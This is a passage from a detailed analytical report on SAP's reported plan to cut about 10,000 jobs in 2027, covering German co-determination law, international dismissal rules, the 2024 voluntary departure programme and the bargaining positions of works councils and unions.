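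The 2014 agreement allowed SAP to shrink the board from 18 members to 12. On the smaller board, unions could still nominate candidates for some of the German seats, but there would be no separate ballot for these candidates, so all of them might lose. The unions asked the labour courts to declare these rules invalid.

The unions lost in October 2018 at the regional labour court of Baden-Württemberg, which held that an SE agreement did not have to preserve guaranteed union seats. The Federal Labour Court was inclined to disagree and asked the EU Court how to read the directive. The main question in the case, C-677/20, was whether a conversion had to preserve the separate ballot as one of the "elements of employee involvement", or whether the negotiators could give it up as only a detail of German election procedure.

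On 18 October 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) ruled for the unions, holding that the SE agreement must provide for a separate ballot if national law required one before the conversion. The Court added that the right to nominate candidates could not be limited to German unions and must extend to every union represented in the SE, its subsidiaries and its establishments. In March 2023 the Federal Labour Court applied the ruling and declared SAP's rules for the 12-member board invalid. The amendment of November 2023 then adjusted the procedure for appointing employee members in 2024.

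The case secured a way for unions to get onto the board but did not change the balance of votes there. In its list of board members, SAP describes Hahn as a board member of ver.di's group at SAP and Nicolas Sabatier as a member of the French union CFE-CGC. It mentions no link to IG Metall for any of the nine. A union representative on the board can question executives directly about job cuts, but the same duty of confidentiality would stop the representative from passing on the answers.

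### How France, the United States and India compare with Germany

Below group level, each country's law determines how quickly SAP can dismiss people. The table assumes that SAP plans to dismiss 600 developers at one large site in each of four countries and presents its plans on 31 January 2027. Each developer has ten years' service, and no agreement bans dismissals.

| | Who can delay the dismissals | Approximate end of employment | Severance the law itself requires |
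|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The works council, with no fixed time limit | 30 September 2027, if talks take three months | None, unless there is a social plan |
| France | The works council for up to four months, then the state labour office for up to three weeks | Late September 2027 | 2.5 months' pay |
| United States | Nobody, though the employer must give 60 days' notice | Early April 2027 | None |
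| India | Nobody, in a software office | Early March 2027 | About five months' pay, for employees whom the law counts as workers |

Job cuts take about as long in France as in Germany, but the delay is more predictable. A company with at least 50 employees that plans ten or more dismissals within 30 days must draw up a job protection plan (*plan de sauvegarde de l'emploi*), with measures such as retraining and help in finding work. The works council has two to four months to give its opinion, depending on the number of dismissals, and the employer can proceed once that time is up. The labour office must then approve the plan or an agreement between the employer and the unions. Dismissals without this approval are void. In a company of SAP's size, employees can also take paid redeployment leave of at least four months, which would push the end date beyond September.

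French law expressly accepts technological change as a ground for dismissal, so SAP could cite AI as its reason there without showing that it was in financial difficulty. It would still have to look for other posts in France for the people affected. Works councils can also delay the use of AI tools. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI applications it was already testing until it had finished consulting its works council.

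In the United States, most employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, as long as they do not discriminate or break a contract. Federal law requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A layoff at one site counts as "mass" if it affects at least 500 people, or at least 50 people who make up a third of the workforce there. SAP could therefore dismiss 300 people at a site of 2,000 without notice under this law. Some states are stricter, and California requires notice for 50 or more layoffs within 30 days. An employer that breaks the federal rule owes up to 60 days' pay and benefits, so it can in effect pay staff instead of giving them notice.

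The strictest part of India's dismissal law does not cover software companies. It requires factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers to get government permission before making workers redundant. Since a new labour code came into force in November 2025, an employer in SAP's position has had to give one month's notice or pay instead, inform the authorities, and pay severance of 15 days' wages for each year of service. The code excludes managers, and lawyers dispute how many software engineers count as workers. Engineers who do are entitled by statute to more severance than their colleagues in Germany, though German social plans usually pay far more.

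SAP would keep paying employees during the procedure. If the 600 developers each earned €7,000 a month, employing them from the start of April to the end of September would cost €25.2 million. That is how much more the German timeline would cost than the American one at German salaries, before any severance.

### Does strong protection in Germany push cuts abroad?

If the worldwide target were fixed, every job saved in Germany would require cutting one elsewhere. WirtschaftsWoche's insider described such a trade-off with the United States, but no published document shows that SAP calculates this way.

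The 2024 programme, however, does not suggest that job protection kept cuts out of Germany. About 3,500 people in Germany left with severance, out of some 10,000 jobs lost worldwide, according to heise. That is 35% of the total. Germany's share of the workforce was smaller, judging by the works council newsletter that Schick described. It had about 25,000 recipients at SAP's two main German companies, or about 23% of SAP's employees. These figures are rounded and may not be directly comparable. Protection seems to have affected how people left, and what SAP paid them, more than how many left.

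Shifting cuts from Germany to other countries would also change how much SAP saves. If a developer cost SAP €120,000 a year in Germany and €40,000 in India, both hypothetical figures, SAP would have to cut 1,500 posts in India to save the €60 million a year it could save by cutting 500 in Germany. A company that wanted to save money would not readily replace German cuts with Indian ones, even though Indian law allows them much sooner. The United States combines high salaries with weak job protection, so extra cuts are more likely there if too few people leave in Germany. This is an inference from costs and law, and SAP would also have to consider which products and customers each team serves.

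Job protection may have more effect on where SAP hires. If SAP expected German jobs to be slow and expensive to cut, it could recruit some of its new data scientists elsewhere and let the German workforce shrink as people retired. Jobs would then move abroad over several years without a large round of dismissals in Germany. No report indicates where SAP plans to recruit.

The SE works council would find it hard to take a common position on the job cuts, because its German, French and Spanish members represent employees who may be competing to keep the same jobs. Employees in the United States and India have no members on the council and cannot vote for the supervisory board.

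## Voluntary departures and the record of SAP's 2024 programme

If SAP cuts jobs in Germany in 2027, it will probably begin by paying people to leave, whatever the October agreement says about dismissals. It did this in 2024, in a worldwide programme that cost about €3.1 billion. SAP still ended that year with more employees than it started with, because it was also hiring.

### How a voluntary departure programme works

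In a voluntary departure programme, the employer offers money to employees who agree to end their contracts. The employer decides who may apply, for example everyone at a site, certain departments or people above a certain age. Interested employees apply by a deadline, and those the employer accepts sign a termination agreement with a leaving date. Employees who do not apply keep their jobs.

Severance usually depends on monthly pay and years of service. Many employers add a bonus for employees who sign quickly or have children, and some cap the total. heise online's *Severance pay, retirement* reported that employees with 20 or more years' service could receive 33.5 months' salary in SAP's 2024 programme in Germany, though SAP did not confirm the amount. At that rate, someone with 20 years' service and a salary of €7,000 a month would receive €234,500 before tax, compared with €70,000 under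 the common German yardstick of half a month's pay per year of service.

Early retirement replaces the lump sum with regular payments until the employee draws a pension. People who have paid into the state pension for 35 years can draw it from the age of 63, at a reduced rate, so someone who leaves at 57 would need six years of payments. An employer that paid 60% of a €7,000 monthly salary for those six years would spend €302,400.

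Early retirees also remain bound by their terms for years. About 40 people who had taken early retirement from SAP before the 2024 programme sued for a later pay rise and an inflation bonus that active employees received. The Mannheim labour court ruled against them, according to KLIEMT.HR Lawyers (2024), which represented SAP.

German courts give employers a lot of freedom to refuse applicants for voluntary departure. In 2010 the Federal Labour Court accepted an offer that excluded older employees, reasoning that they kept their jobs. In 2016 the regional labour court in Düsseldorf let an employer allocate places in the order applications arrived. SAP's spokesperson warned in 2024 that the company would probably not make everyone an offer, because it wanted to keep critical know-how.

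### What leaving does to unemployment benefit

The Federal Employment Agency normally withholds unemployment benefit for twelve weeks from people who give up a job without good cause, including by signing a termination agreement. A twelve-week suspension also cuts the total entitlement by at least a quarter. A long-serving employee of 58 would lose six of 24 months, and one of 45 would lose three of twelve. Employees keep the full entitlement if they first claim more than a year after leaving, which those with a large severance payment may be able to afford.

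The agency makes an exception for people whose employer would otherwise have dismissed them for business reasons. It does not impose the block if the employer had firmly announced the dismissal, the job ends no earlier than it would have with proper notice, and severance is no more than half a month's pay per year of service. If severance is higher, the agency checks whether the dismissal would have been lawful. At the rate reported for 2024, severance for SAP's long-serving employees would have been far above that limit.

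The dispute over the October agreement therefore matters even to employees who want to leave. If the agreement bans dismissals for business reasons, SAP could not lawfully have dismissed them, and they would find it hard to avoid the block on benefit. Without a ban, those whose work is about to end have a better chance of receiving benefit straight away.

### Why employers pay for consent

With a termination agreement, SAP would not have to meet the legal conditions for a dismissal. A ban on dismissals would not stop an employee from agreeing to leave. SAP and the employee can also choose a leaving date before the notice period would have ended. Employees who sign can rarely undo the agreement unless the employer deceived, threatened or unfairly pressured them. Departures that SAP prompts through these agreements can still count towards the threshold for a social plan.

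Severance has to be high enough to compete with staying. Take a developer with 20 years' service and a monthly salary of €7,000 whose work ends in February 2027. If SAP could not give notice until January 2029, the developer could stay until the end of August 2029 and earn another 30 months' pay, or €210,000. The severance reported for 2024 would have been €24,500 more, and the developer could have started another job at once, so similar terms would tempt even employees with firm protection against dismissal.

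But employees decide for themselves whether to volunteer, and their reasons have little to do with whether SAP still needs their work. A developer with skills in demand can take the money and move to a competitor, while a colleague whose product SAP is discontinuing may have no other offer and stay. People close to retirement also have good reason to apply, including some who would have left soon without a payment. SAP can't make the employees it most wants to lose apply, and if it turns down applicants it needs, it keeps people who have said they would rather leave.

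### What SAP planned in 2024 and what happened

On 23 January 2024, SAP (2024) announced a restructuring that would affect about 8,000 positions and cost around €2 billion. The aims included a stronger focus on AI products and savings from using AI internally. In July it raised the number of positions to between 9,000 and 10,000 and the estimated cost to about €3 billion, mainly because more employees than expected wanted to leave. By then it had booked €2.9 billion, according to Fudzilla (2024). SAP's *Financial Performance* reports a final charge of €3,144 million for the year.

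| | Plan in early 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Posts cut worldwide | About 8,000 | About 10,000 |
| Germany | About 2,600 posts | About 3,500 departures |
| Restructuring cost | About €2 billion | €3.1 billion |
| Workforce at the end of 2024, in full-time equivalents | Similar to the 107,602 of a year earlier | 109,121 |

SAP said in its announcement that voluntary leave and retraining together would cover most of the 8,000 positions, but gave no number for either, so the cost per person is uncertain. Spread over 10,000 posts, €3.1 billion is about €314,000 each. If SAP had covered 2,000 of those posts by retraining people at little cost, the average for each person who left would be about €393,000.

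In January 2024, SAP expected the programme to add about €0.5 billion to its operating profit in 2025. At that rate, SAP would need more than six years to recover the programme's €3.1 billion cost. SAP made that estimate when it planned 8,000 cuts, and it was spending part of the savings on new staff, so the cuts alone should recover their cost sooner.

A second programme at the same cost per post would again come to about €3.1 billion for 10,000 posts. SAP could afford it, since it expects free cash flow of about €10 billion in 2026. But with such a programme, it could meet its target of slower cost growth in 2027 only by excluding the restructuring charge, as it does in its preferred measure of profit.

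### What the works council negotiated

SAP and its employee representatives agreed on a voluntary programme for employees over 55, according to Eurofound's *SAP, Internal restructuring in World* (2024). That age limit probably applied only to early retirement, because about 40% of applicants in Germany reportedly wanted severance instead. The works council also agreed the criteria SAP would use to choose among applicants, which SAP called "objective" but did not publish. The plan ruled out compulsory redundancies in Germany.

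Heise online, citing Handelsblatt, reported that around 5,300 people had applied by the end-of-May deadline, twice as many as SAP had planned for. SAP was due to tell them on 17 June whether it would make them an offer. About 3,500 left, so roughly a third of the applicants stayed, either because SAP refused them or because they changed their minds. No published figure shows how many were in each group.

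The council thus secured a voluntary programme and a say in how SAP selected applicants, but it did not hold down the number of cuts. Managers told Handelsblatt in June that there was some scope for deeper cuts, and a month later SAP raised its worldwide total. Aussiedlerbote's *SAP is cutting more jobs than planned* quotes Klein as explaining that the programme had "a higher acceptance rate". If SAP had based the original 8,000 on which posts it no longer needed, the extra 1,000 to 2,000 came at least partly from employees' wish to leave.

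### Who left

SAP's *Social Data*, a set of workforce figures, gives the share of employees in each age group who left in a year. The older group's share differs noticeably from the other groups' in two regions.

| Employees who left during the year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMEA, over 50 | 3.1% | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| EMEA, 30 to 50 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Americas, over 50 | 10.7% | 28.3% | 9.7% |
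| Americas, 30 to 50 | 7.3% | 8.2% | 6.8% |

In EMEA, more than a quarter of SAP's employees over 50 left in 2025, seven times the rate among those aged 30 to 50. They must have made up more than half of SAP's departures in the region that year. Many had probably agreed in 2024 to leave and stayed on the payroll until early 2025, when the programme was due to end. Others may have left in SAP's smaller cuts of 2025.

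These figures fit a programme that attracted people by age, but they do not prove that SAP lost the wrong people. Some of those who left may well have worked on older products that SAP wanted to wind down. heise online's *Salary increases at SAP* quotes Eberhard Schick, then chair of the works council, who spoke in 2025 of gaps left by "the departure of many experienced colleagues". He was arguing for a bigger pay rise at the time, so he had a reason to stress the damage.

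Repeating the programme in 2027 might be harder. Over-50s made up 21.4% of SAP's workforce at the end of 2023 and 19.7% two years later, and those keenest to leave have presumably left. The reported focus on product development is new, according to Cornelißen. An early retirement offer to everybody over 55 would be a clumsy way to reduce the number of developers. SAP could limit the offer to certain teams, but fewer people would then be eligible, and it might have to pay each of them more.

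### Ten thousand posts fewer, 1,500 employees more

SAP's headcount rose in 2024 despite the job cuts, because headcount also reflects hiring and acquisitions. The workforce fell by almost 3,000 in the second quarter, to 105,315, then grew by about 3,800 by the end of December. Over the whole year it rose by 1,519 full-time equivalents, 912 of them from acquisitions.

EMEA in 2025 is an even clearer case. About 4,700 people, or 9.4% of the region's employees, left that year, yet the workforce ended the year 36 full-time equivalents larger, so SAP must have added almost exactly as many people as it lost. By heise's count, which Cornelißen cites, SAP has added about 15,000 jobs worldwide since 2024. Subtracting the 10,000 posts cut leaves 5,000, close to the increase of about 4,400 between the end of 2023 and June 2026.

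A company that replaces most of the employees who leave changes the composition of its workforce more than its size. This is little comfort to individual employees, because hiring a 28-year-old data scientist in Bangalore keeps headcount steady but does not help a 56-year-old developer who leaves Walldorf.

### From one large programme to 1–2% a year

In July 2025 Klein said that SAP would replace large rounds of cuts with smaller yearly ones, which might affect 1% of jobs in some years and 2% in others. He told dpa-AFX that SAP would still grow overall, but that its workforce would grow more slowly than its revenue. According to heise, the cuts began in September under the name "Project Mongoose". SAP had about 109,000 employees at the time, so 2% meant up to 2,200 jobs. Asam compared the yearly cuts to brushing one's teeth, while employee representatives objected that they served short-term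 financial goals.

The 10,000 cuts that Bloomberg reported would take four and a half to nine years at that pace. If the report is right, SAP gave up the gradual approach after little more than a year. Its faster use of AI or investors' worries about software companies may explain the change, but SAP has not said that it has changed course.

Project Mongoose barely shows in SAP's restructuring costs. SAP booked €19 million in the first half of 2026, which would pay for about 60 departures at the 2024 average of €314,000 a post, whereas one per cent of the workforce is more than 1,100 people. Either SAP cut far fewer posts than that in those months, or it made most of the cuts by not replacing people who left, or it recorded the severance under ordinary staff costs.

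### How far could a hiring freeze shrink SAP?

Cornelißen reports that in July 2026 SAP stopped almost all hiring and internal travel to pay for its growing use of AI. A hiring freeze is the cheapest way to reduce a workforce because it requires no severance or dismissals, but its speed depends on how many people leave anyway.

SAP ended 2025 with 111,397 employees, up 1,424 from 109,973 a year earlier. During the year it hired 10,241 people from outside and 8,993 left, a net gain of 1,248. Acquisitions and differences in counting may account for the other 176.

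If SAP had hired nobody in 2025 and the same 8,993 people had left, its workforce would have shrunk by 8.1%, to 102,404. A hiring freeze alone would have come within about 1,000 of the reported 10,000 cuts. But the 8,993 include people SAP had paid to leave. Turnover fell from 8.2% at the end of 2025 to 5.6% by June 2026. SAP linked the fall to its 2025 restructuring programmes. The lower rate is a better guide to how many people leave without a payout.

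| Assumed departures in a year | People who leave | Workforce after one year | Short of 10,000 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2025 | 8,993 | 102,404 | 1,007 |
| 6.0%, the rate in 2023 | 6,684 | 104,713 | 3,316 |
| 5.6%, the rate in June 2026 | 6,238 | 105,159 | 3,762 |

The table is based on the workforce at the end of 2025, with no outside hiring, no acquisitions and a constant rate of departures. It uses the 5.6% as an annual rate, as the matching 2025 figures suggest. On these assumptions, a complete hiring freeze without a severance programme would reduce the workforce by 6,000 to 7,000 people in a year and by 10,000 in about 20 months.

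In practice the reduction would probably be smaller. SAP still wants to recruit data scientists and customer-facing staff, and employees may be less willing to leave while other technology companies are cutting jobs. Turnover among SAP employees under 30 fell from 14.7% in 2022 to 7.1% in 2025, even though the company was running programmes to reduce its workforce.

The freeze of July 2026 does not seem to have been complete either. At an annual rate of 5.6%, SAP would have lost more than 2,000 people by mid-November, more than the 1,369 by which headcount grew in the first half of the year. But Asam said in November that headcount had risen slightly during 2026. Staff from Dremio and Prior Labs, two software companies whose acquisitions SAP completed in July, may explain part of the gap.

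A hiring freeze also poorly suits a company that wants to rebuild its product development and sales, because it cuts posts wherever people happen to resign. It cuts the fewest in Europe, where employees seldom leave without a severance offer. In 2023 only 4.1% of SAP's staff in EMEA left. At that rate, a freeze would remove about 1,000 of the roughly 25,000 people at SAP's two main German companies in a year, far fewer than left under the 2024 programme.

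## How employee representatives have responded

Employee representatives said little to the press in the days after Bloomberg's report. Cornelißen reports only one reaction, from the unnamed representative who confirmed the January date to WirtschaftsWoche, and does not mention that person's opinion of the cuts. BÖRSE ONLINE's *Börsennachrichten & Aktienanalysen* carried a news agency round-up on 26 November that quoted SAP and a bank analyst. Netzwoche cited Klein four days later. Neither article quotes a works council, IG Metall, ver.di or an employee member of the supervisory board.

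The representatives may have said more inside the company. A works council must call a staff meeting every quarter, and these meetings are closed to the press. SAP said it had decided nothing, so the representatives had no official plan to oppose in public, and a council may prefer to see a plan before it makes demands.

The representative who confirmed the date evidently knew something about the timetable, but may have learned it either from SAP or from colleagues who had seen the lists. The remark is therefore not evidence that SAP had begun formal consultation.

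The statements on record from named speakers are older and concern the yearly cuts of 1–2% that SAP announced in July 2025. They show what the speakers objected to then, but not how they would respond to 10,000 job cuts.

### July 2025: Schick on replacing people instead of training them

On 24 July 2025, Eberhard Schick, then chair of SAP SE's works council, responded to the yearly cuts. He told dpa-AFX that if SAP wanted to replace 1–2% of its workforce every year, that showed a change of culture at the company. He wanted SAP to spend the severance money on training employees instead, especially in AI.

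He complained that SAP would swap some employees for others, and used the German verb *austauschen*, to exchange. Klein described the plan similarly, saying that SAP would need fewer people in some kinds of job and more in others, such as AI and data, and that AI would change practically every job function.

Schick and Klein largely agreed about what would happen to the jobs, but disagreed about whether SAP should fill the new ones with existing employees. Schick did not say how many employees could make the move, and Klein did not say how many SAP had tried to retrain. AI training would also not help everyone, because SAP was handing parts of its sales business to partner firms at the time, and salespeople whose customers moved to a partner would lose that work however well trained they were.

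Schick expected only voluntary departures, and he might have objected more sharply if he had expected dismissals.

### Autumn 2025: Hahn on short-term targets

The SE works council went further a few months later. In an internal email that Handelsblatt obtained, it expressed "deep concern" about the yearly cuts and warned of "long-term damage" to SAP, heise reported. Its chair, Andreas Hahn, told Handelsblatt that the cuts seemed to serve short-term financial goals more than a strategic transformation. He thought the executive board could make job cuts a permanent tool for meeting its financial targets.

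SAP replied that it was continuously improving its processes and structures because AI and the cloud were transforming its industry. It also cited "targeted investments in training and hiring in critical growth areas". This answers part of Schick's criticism. However, SAP gave no figure for training, so outsiders cannot tell whether training was a real alternative to severance or a small addition to it.

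The reply is a weaker answer to Hahn. SAP could have shown that the cuts were strategic by naming the products or tasks it was giving up, but it named none. But Hahn did not prove his case, because a company can want to change its products and raise its profits at the same time. His worry that job cuts would become a permanent instrument was reasonable, because Klein had announced cuts that would recur every year.

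Hahn's council also complained that the executive board had not clearly explained what savings it planned or how they would affect sites and customers. SAP did not tell heise which regions or departments it would cut, or whether it would use its new performance evaluation programme to choose the posts. It may have told the council more, then or later. If the complaint was justified, though, the council has reason to press for country figures early in 2027.

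### The works council elections of spring 2026

When Nathalie Boulay replaced Schick as chair of the SAP SE works council in April 2026, the lists backed by the two unions lost both top posts they had held (IG Metall, 2026).

| List | Top post before the election | Top post afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wir für Dich ("We for you") | Chair of the group works council (Gisela Weckbach) | Chair of the SAP SE council (Boulay); Weckbach expected to keep the group post |
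| Triple E | None named | First deputy chair (Harald Duffner) |
| Stark & Mut ("Strong and courage") | None named | Second deputy chair (Martin Adam) |
| Pro Mitbestimmung, backed by IG Metall | Chair of the SAP SE council (Schick) | None |
| upgrade – wir sind ver.di | Deputy chair of the SAP SE council (Christian Althaus) | None |

The union lists lost these posts but may have kept their seats. When several lists compete, employees vote for a list, and each list receives seats in proportion to its votes. The council members then elect the chair and deputy by majority, so lists that work together can take every top post even if an excluded list won many votes. IG Metall regretted that the others had rejected its proposal to share the posts according to the election result.

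IG Metall has done better elsewhere. Its *Works Council Elections* (2026) reports that the union had won about 75% of the votes when half of the companies in its industries had been counted. This interim figure comes from the union itself and measures votes, whereas the table shows who won posts. Still, it is unusual in those industries for IG Metall's list to hold none of the top posts on a works council. One likely reason is that SAP has no collective wage agreement, so the union cannot point employees there to a pay deal it has won for them.

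The chair can sign a works agreement only after the council approves it by majority vote. The union lists can argue against an agreement but cannot block it if the other lists vote together. They do have one useful minority right, because a quarter of the council's members can require it to let an official of a union represented on the council attend its meetings as an adviser. The next regular election is not due until spring 2030, so Boulay's majority would not face the voters during talks in 2027.

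The April vote did not decide who leads the works council of SAP Deutschland or the SE works council.

### How far the representatives disagree

In early 2025, the works council and IG Metall still agreed publicly. They jointly announced that SAP would raise salaries by an average of 2.4%, after they had demanded at least 5%. Julia Wegner, the IG Metall official responsible, called the result "more than inadequate", heise online reported. SAP replied that the increase was 5.3% including its pension contributions and employee shares.

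By October 2026, IG Metall was attacking the job-security framework. If the council of SAP SE or the group works council signed it, the chair of that council probably came from Boulay's list. The dispute is the clearest sign that the union and the council differ over strategy, because IG Metall judges an agreement by whether it expressly bans dismissals and says the council settled for rules on severance.

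Each position serves a different group of employees. About 5,300 people in Germany applied to leave in 2024, and a council that negotiates good severance helps people like them. A ban on dismissals does more for a 45-year-old developer who wants to stay and has few other job offers.

The lists' names are limited evidence of how they would bargain. Boulay's list says it stands for constructive cooperation, but that is a campaign slogan, and a cooperative council can still bargain hard. The two unions may not agree with each other either. Hahn belongs to ver.di's group at SAP, so his comments may be close to that union's view, but he made them as chair of the SE works council.

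Age may divide employees more than union membership does. Johannes Reich of Pro Mitbestimmung complained in the 2025 pay dispute that SAP's salary system seriously disadvantaged employees in the first ten years of their careers. If SAP dismissed staff, social selection would also put many of them among the first to go. Early retirement protects them by freeing up older colleagues' positions, so a works council that secured a generous offer for people over 55 would also help younger staff if enough older staff accepted it.

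### What each side would want from negotiations

No employee representative has published demands for 2027, and SAP has not confirmed that there is anything to negotiate. But the representatives' earlier statements and legal positions suggest what each would ask for.

The employee side would want SAP to make fewer cuts and justify those that remain. Hahn's criticism leads to this demand, since a council that suspects the programme is driven by a financial target will ask which work is disappearing in each department. Every post SAP keeps reduces its savings. JPMorgan analyst Toby Ogg assumed that each employee costs SAP €150,000 a year and that the company would reinvest half of what it saved. BÖRSE ONLINE reported that, on that basis, 10,000 cuts would add €750 million a year to adjusted operating profit, probably in full only from 2028. Dropping 1,000 of the cuts would reduce that by €75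 million.

Retraining is the demand on which the two sides could most easily agree, because SAP says it wants it too. Six months of full-time training for a developer on €7,000 a month would cost €42,000 in salary, plus the course. SAP's 2024 programme cost more than seven times as much per post. But someone who retrains stays on the payroll, so SAP gains only if that person fills a post it would otherwise have recruited for. The data science posts Klein wants to fill are of this kind, and SAP could reserve some of them for its own staff at little cost, though not everyone whose work disappears would qualify.

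SAP and the employees who want to leave both benefit from an attractive severance offer, up to a point. SAP needs enough volunteers, and the works council can present a higher payment as a success. SAP and IG Metall disagree about what should happen if too few people volunteer. SAP would prefer to be able to dismiss people, while IG Metall's position implies that SAP should have to improve its offer until enough employees accept.

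SAP would also want a quick agreement. If, hypothetically, 2,000 of the posts were in Germany, each month of delay would cost it €25 million in savings at Ogg's figure of €150,000 per employee a year, and probably more, since German salaries are high by SAP's worldwide standards. The council has no similar reason to hurry, and its members would rather have time to check SAP's figures, although a long negotiation also leaves thousands of employees unsure whether they will keep their jobs.

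The hardest issue to negotiate may be who leaves. SAP would want to turn down volunteers it needs and make offers in the teams it plans to shrink. Employee representatives would want criteria that employees can check. They have reason to distrust managers' ratings, because the size of each person's pay rise in 2025 depended on such a rating, and half of the workforce received less than the average.

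SAP has also been hiring partly to make its workforce younger, according to the same BÖRSE ONLINE round-up. Outside insolvency, an employer may not use dismissals for that purpose, so SAP would have to rely on hiring and voluntary departures. That gives it another reason to want the council's help with an offer that older employees will accept.

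## Whether negotiations can change the number of jobs cut

Bloomberg's sources said the number of job cuts could change in talks with employee representatives, but not in which direction or by how much. Most readers will take this to mean that talks could save jobs. That conclusion rests on a short argument:

1. Employee representatives have bargaining power over the cuts in Germany.
2. Germany's share of the 10,000 is large enough to matter.
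3. SAP would not replace the posts it keeps in Germany with cuts in other countries.
4. Negotiations can therefore reduce the worldwide total.

The third step is the least certain. Even if all the steps hold, talks would probably save hundreds of jobs, not thousands. They could also increase the number of jobs cut, as in 2024, because good severance terms attract more volunteers.

### How much the representatives can influence the number

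SAP's works councils cannot veto job cuts, but they can slow the cuts and make them more expensive. They can also offer something SAP wants, such as a signed list of names or, if the October agreement bans dismissals, consent to exceptions.

This may not save many jobs. Laßmann and Riegel report that employers very rarely abandon a planned operational change, though works councils more often manage to soften one. The two advisers studied only cases that ended in an agreement, so their collection cannot show how often a council asked for fewer cuts and did not get them.

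In their experience, a council gets better results if it is willing to fight, knows the law, has the support of the workforce and the union, and stays united. An employer that notices deep disagreements within the council usually concedes little. SAP SE's council is vulnerable to this because its two union lists hold none of the top posts and IG Metall has publicly attacked the October agreement. But the lists that elected Boulay can still outvote the others and present SAP with a single position.

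Laßmann and Riegel add that the two sides agree more easily when an alternative helps employees and costs the employer little more. One example is retraining a developer for a post that SAP would otherwise fill from outside. If SAP wants to stop developing a product altogether, the council has much less to propose.

A council is unlikely to save many posts just by making cuts more expensive. If each cut costs €314,000, the 2024 average, and saves €150,000 a year, as the JPMorgan analyst assumed, SAP would recover the cost in about 25 months. If the council won another €50,000 per person, this would take about 29 months, and the extra four months would hardly persuade SAP to keep a post it no longer wanted.

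Outside Germany, many employees have nobody to negotiate for them. SAP reports that a union, a works council or a collective agreement covered 49% of its employees in 2025. For the rest, any change in the number of jobs cut would have to come from SAP or from talks held elsewhere.

### Two estimates of Germany's share

Because SAP's plans for Germany are unknown, any estimate has to start from the country's share of SAP's staff or of earlier cuts.

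SAP had about 25,000 employees in Germany in late 2024, or 23% of the group, according to investing.com's *SAP cuts 1 in 7 jobs in Germany* (2024), which cites Handelsblatt. The headcount matches the circulation of the works council's newsletter. The Dutch-language trade magazine Computable described the 5,300 people interested in leaving that year as a fifth of SAP's German staff, which implies a total of about 26,500.

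The estimate of 25,000 German employees is better than the figure of just over 15,500 in Eurofound's *SAP, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2024), because the newsletter went to more than 15,500 people at SAP SE alone. But 25,000 may be too high for 2026. If SAP hired nobody in Germany to replace the 3,500 people who left, the country's share of the workforce would now be about 19%.

Germany's share of the 2024 departures was higher. It was 35% if SAP cut 10,000 jobs worldwide, or 39% if it cut 9,000, the low end of the company's range.

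The table applies the 23% and the 35% to a new programme of 10,000 cuts. It assumes that talks save a quarter of the German posts, which is an illustration, not a forecast.

| | Germany's share equals its share of staff (23%) | Germany's share equals its share of 2024 departures (35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned cuts in Germany | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Posts that talks save | 575 | 875 |
| Worldwide cuts if SAP replaces none of them elsewhere | 9,425 | 9,125 |
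| Worldwide cuts if SAP replaces half of them elsewhere | About 9,710 | About 9,560 |
| Worldwide cuts if SAP replaces all of them elsewhere | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At best, then, saving a quarter of the German posts would reduce the worldwide total of 10,000 cuts by 6% to 9%. To bring the total down to 9,000, talks would have to save about 43% of the German posts if Germany has the lower share of the cuts, or about 29% if it has the higher share.

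Saving these jobs would matter a great deal to the people who hold them, but their number is small compared with the uncertainty in the reported figure. Bloomberg's sources said "at least" 10,000. If SAP announced 11,000 cuts in January, the extra 1,000 would exceed the number of jobs saved in either column.

### Would SAP cut more jobs in the United States instead?

Cornelißen reports, citing WirtschaftsWoche's insider, that more volunteers in Germany would mean fewer cuts in the United States. This trade-off would imply that SAP has a worldwide target, and talks in Germany would then mainly decide where it makes the cuts. If a works council saved 500 posts in Germany, for example, SAP could cut 500 more in the United States.

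The reported quotas for departments could produce this result without anyone intending it. If a department has 400 employees in Germany, 300 in the United States and 300 in India, and its head has to cut 200 posts, proportional cuts would mean 80 in Germany. If talks reduced these to 60, the head would have to cut 20 more posts in the other two countries to meet the quota. Many of SAP's development teams work across borders, so their managers could face this choice.

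But the trade-off rests on one anonymous person's account, and the 2024 cuts suggest otherwise. SAP first planned 8,000 cuts, about 5,400 of them outside Germany. If the total had stayed at 8,000, the extra German departures would have reduced the cuts elsewhere to about 4,500. Instead, SAP raised the total and cut between 5,500 and 6,500 jobs elsewhere.

In 2024, extra volunteers in Germany added to the total number of jobs cut and did not spare anyone abroad. SAP had more than enough German applicants that year, so we cannot tell from 2024 what it would do if too few left. A company can accept more volunteers than it planned for and still look for other jobs to cut when it has too few.

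The trade-off would also depend on which volunteers SAP accepted. Eurofound reports that nearly 2,800 of those who left in Germany took early retirement and just over 600 took severance pay. According to heise online, about 60% of the 5,300 applicants, or some 3,200 people, had asked for early retirement. Nearly nine in ten of them left, compared with about three in ten of the 2,100 or so who had asked for severance. Some applicants may have withdrawn, but the gap is consistent with SAP's stated wish to keep critical know-how. A rush of German applicants in 2027 would help an American team only if SAP accepted them and counted their departures towards the same quota.

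The effect on the total also depends on whether SAP aims to cut a set number of posts or save a set amount of money. With a savings target, successful talks in Germany could lead to more job cuts worldwide. If a German developer cost a hypothetical €120,000 a year and an Indian one €40,000, SAP would have to cut 900 posts in India to make up for keeping 300 in Germany, and the worldwide total would rise by 600. If an American developer cost €180,000, 200 cuts in the United States would save the same sum, and the total would fall by 100.

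The reported quotas for departments suggest a target for posts, but SAP may have derived them from a savings goal.

### What happened to the numbers at other German employers

At other large German employers, talks have usually changed how the company cut jobs more than how many it cut. Volkswagen and the steelmaker thyssenkrupp Steel reached agreements that employees could support, but these still included very large job cuts. Commerzbank is more like SAP in that it cited AI and automation as part of the reason it would need fewer people.

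| | Volkswagen | thyssenkrupp Steel | Commerzbank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts announced before the agreement | No public target | 11,000 posts, of which 6,000 through outsourcing or sale | 3,900 worldwide, 3,300 of them in Germany |
| Cuts after the agreement | More than 35,000 in Germany | 11,000 | 3,900 |
| Deadline | 2030 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Dismissals for business reasons | Banned until the end of 2030 | Banned until September 2030 | The bank sought to avoid them |
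| What employees conceded | Pay rises of about 5%, some bonuses and more than half of the apprenticeships | Shorter hours with less pay, and lower bonuses | No general pay cut |

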